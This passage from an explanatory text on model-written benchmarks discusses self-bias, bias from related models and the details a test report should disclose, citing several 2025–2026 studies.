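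When 12 models write the test, each model's own questions make up only a twelfth of it, so an advantage of 0.41 on those questions raises the model's overall score by about 0.03. Leaving out a model's own questions matters much more when only two or three models write the test. The models also wrote many questions that repeated or paraphrased one another, so the test was effectively shorter than 420 questions.

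The case for excluding a model's scores of itself is stronger. When Margalit and colleagues applied the same scoring to TruthfulQA, a human-written test of common misconceptions, scores from other models correlated with actual accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for models' scores of themselves.

#### Questions by related models

A builder may also want to leave out questions written by models related to the test taker. *RankJudge* (2026), which scores 21 models on how well they judge conversations, shows that the choice of generator can affect a ranking. The researchers built the test once with GPT-5.5 as the generator and again with Claude Opus 4.7. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.917, which rose to 0.979 when the researchers dropped both generators from the rankings. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where the two generators ranked.

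*DevBench* (2026), a programming test, found no significant advantage for models from the generator's family. Three generators from different companies each wrote 684 candidate problems, and the model rankings on the separate problem sets had correlations of at least 0.91. RankJudge had a similar correlation before the generators were dropped, so rankings that agree this well can still rank a generator wrongly. The test for a family effect is therefore stronger evidence in DevBench's favour than the correlations are.

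*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares the accuracy of the generator's model family with that of all other models on the same test. The difference was −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude, which the researchers interpreted as no bias. But a strong family would have a positive difference on any test, and a weak family that benefited from writing the questions could still have a difference near zero. The researchers could correct for this by subtracting the family's difference on tests that other families wrote.

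It can also be difficult to tell which models are related. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Someone building an evaluation should therefore check how often models make the same mistakes, as well as which company made each model.

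### What a report on the test should state

General guidance on testing leaves much of this out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, but doesn't cover how to build a test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, provides a checklist on whether a test measures what it should and recommends publishing the completed list as an appendix. For a model-written test, the report should also state:

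- **The generator and its exact version.** In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.95 out of 1 at finding relevant material in data from GPT-5 mini, but 0.56 in data from Claude Sonnet 4. No other model took this comparison, so Claude's data may simply have been harder. Either way, the score means little without the generator's name.
- **Any privileged information.** AutoBencher's economics test was saturated when the generator worked from memory, but not when it had Wikipedia articles.
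- **The filter models and the rule for dropping questions.** The grammar test M-GATE lowered the relative scores of some filter models' families but not others. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models in its workflow, yet removing easy problems hurt a smaller Qwen model more than DeepSeek's own. Readers can't predict such effects from a company's name, so they need the full list.
- **The checks on the answer key.** The report should say who or what checked the key, how many questions they checked and how many errors they found. Wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias in the SILENCER study. If several models did the checking, their votes are not independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent produced a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where an analysis by question did not.
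- **Scores with and without questions by the test taker and its relatives.** The RankJudge result supports this item, and the invented scores show why the report should adjust for difficulty whenever models are scored on different questions.
- **Agreement with a human-written sample, in both order and scores.** *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 for models' ranks but only 0.75 for their accuracies. *EvalBuilder* (2026) likewise measures the two separately, because a test can keep the right order while shifting or compressing every score. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found that model-written versions of two reading tests were often valid but easier than the human-written originals, which a comparison of ranks alone could miss.
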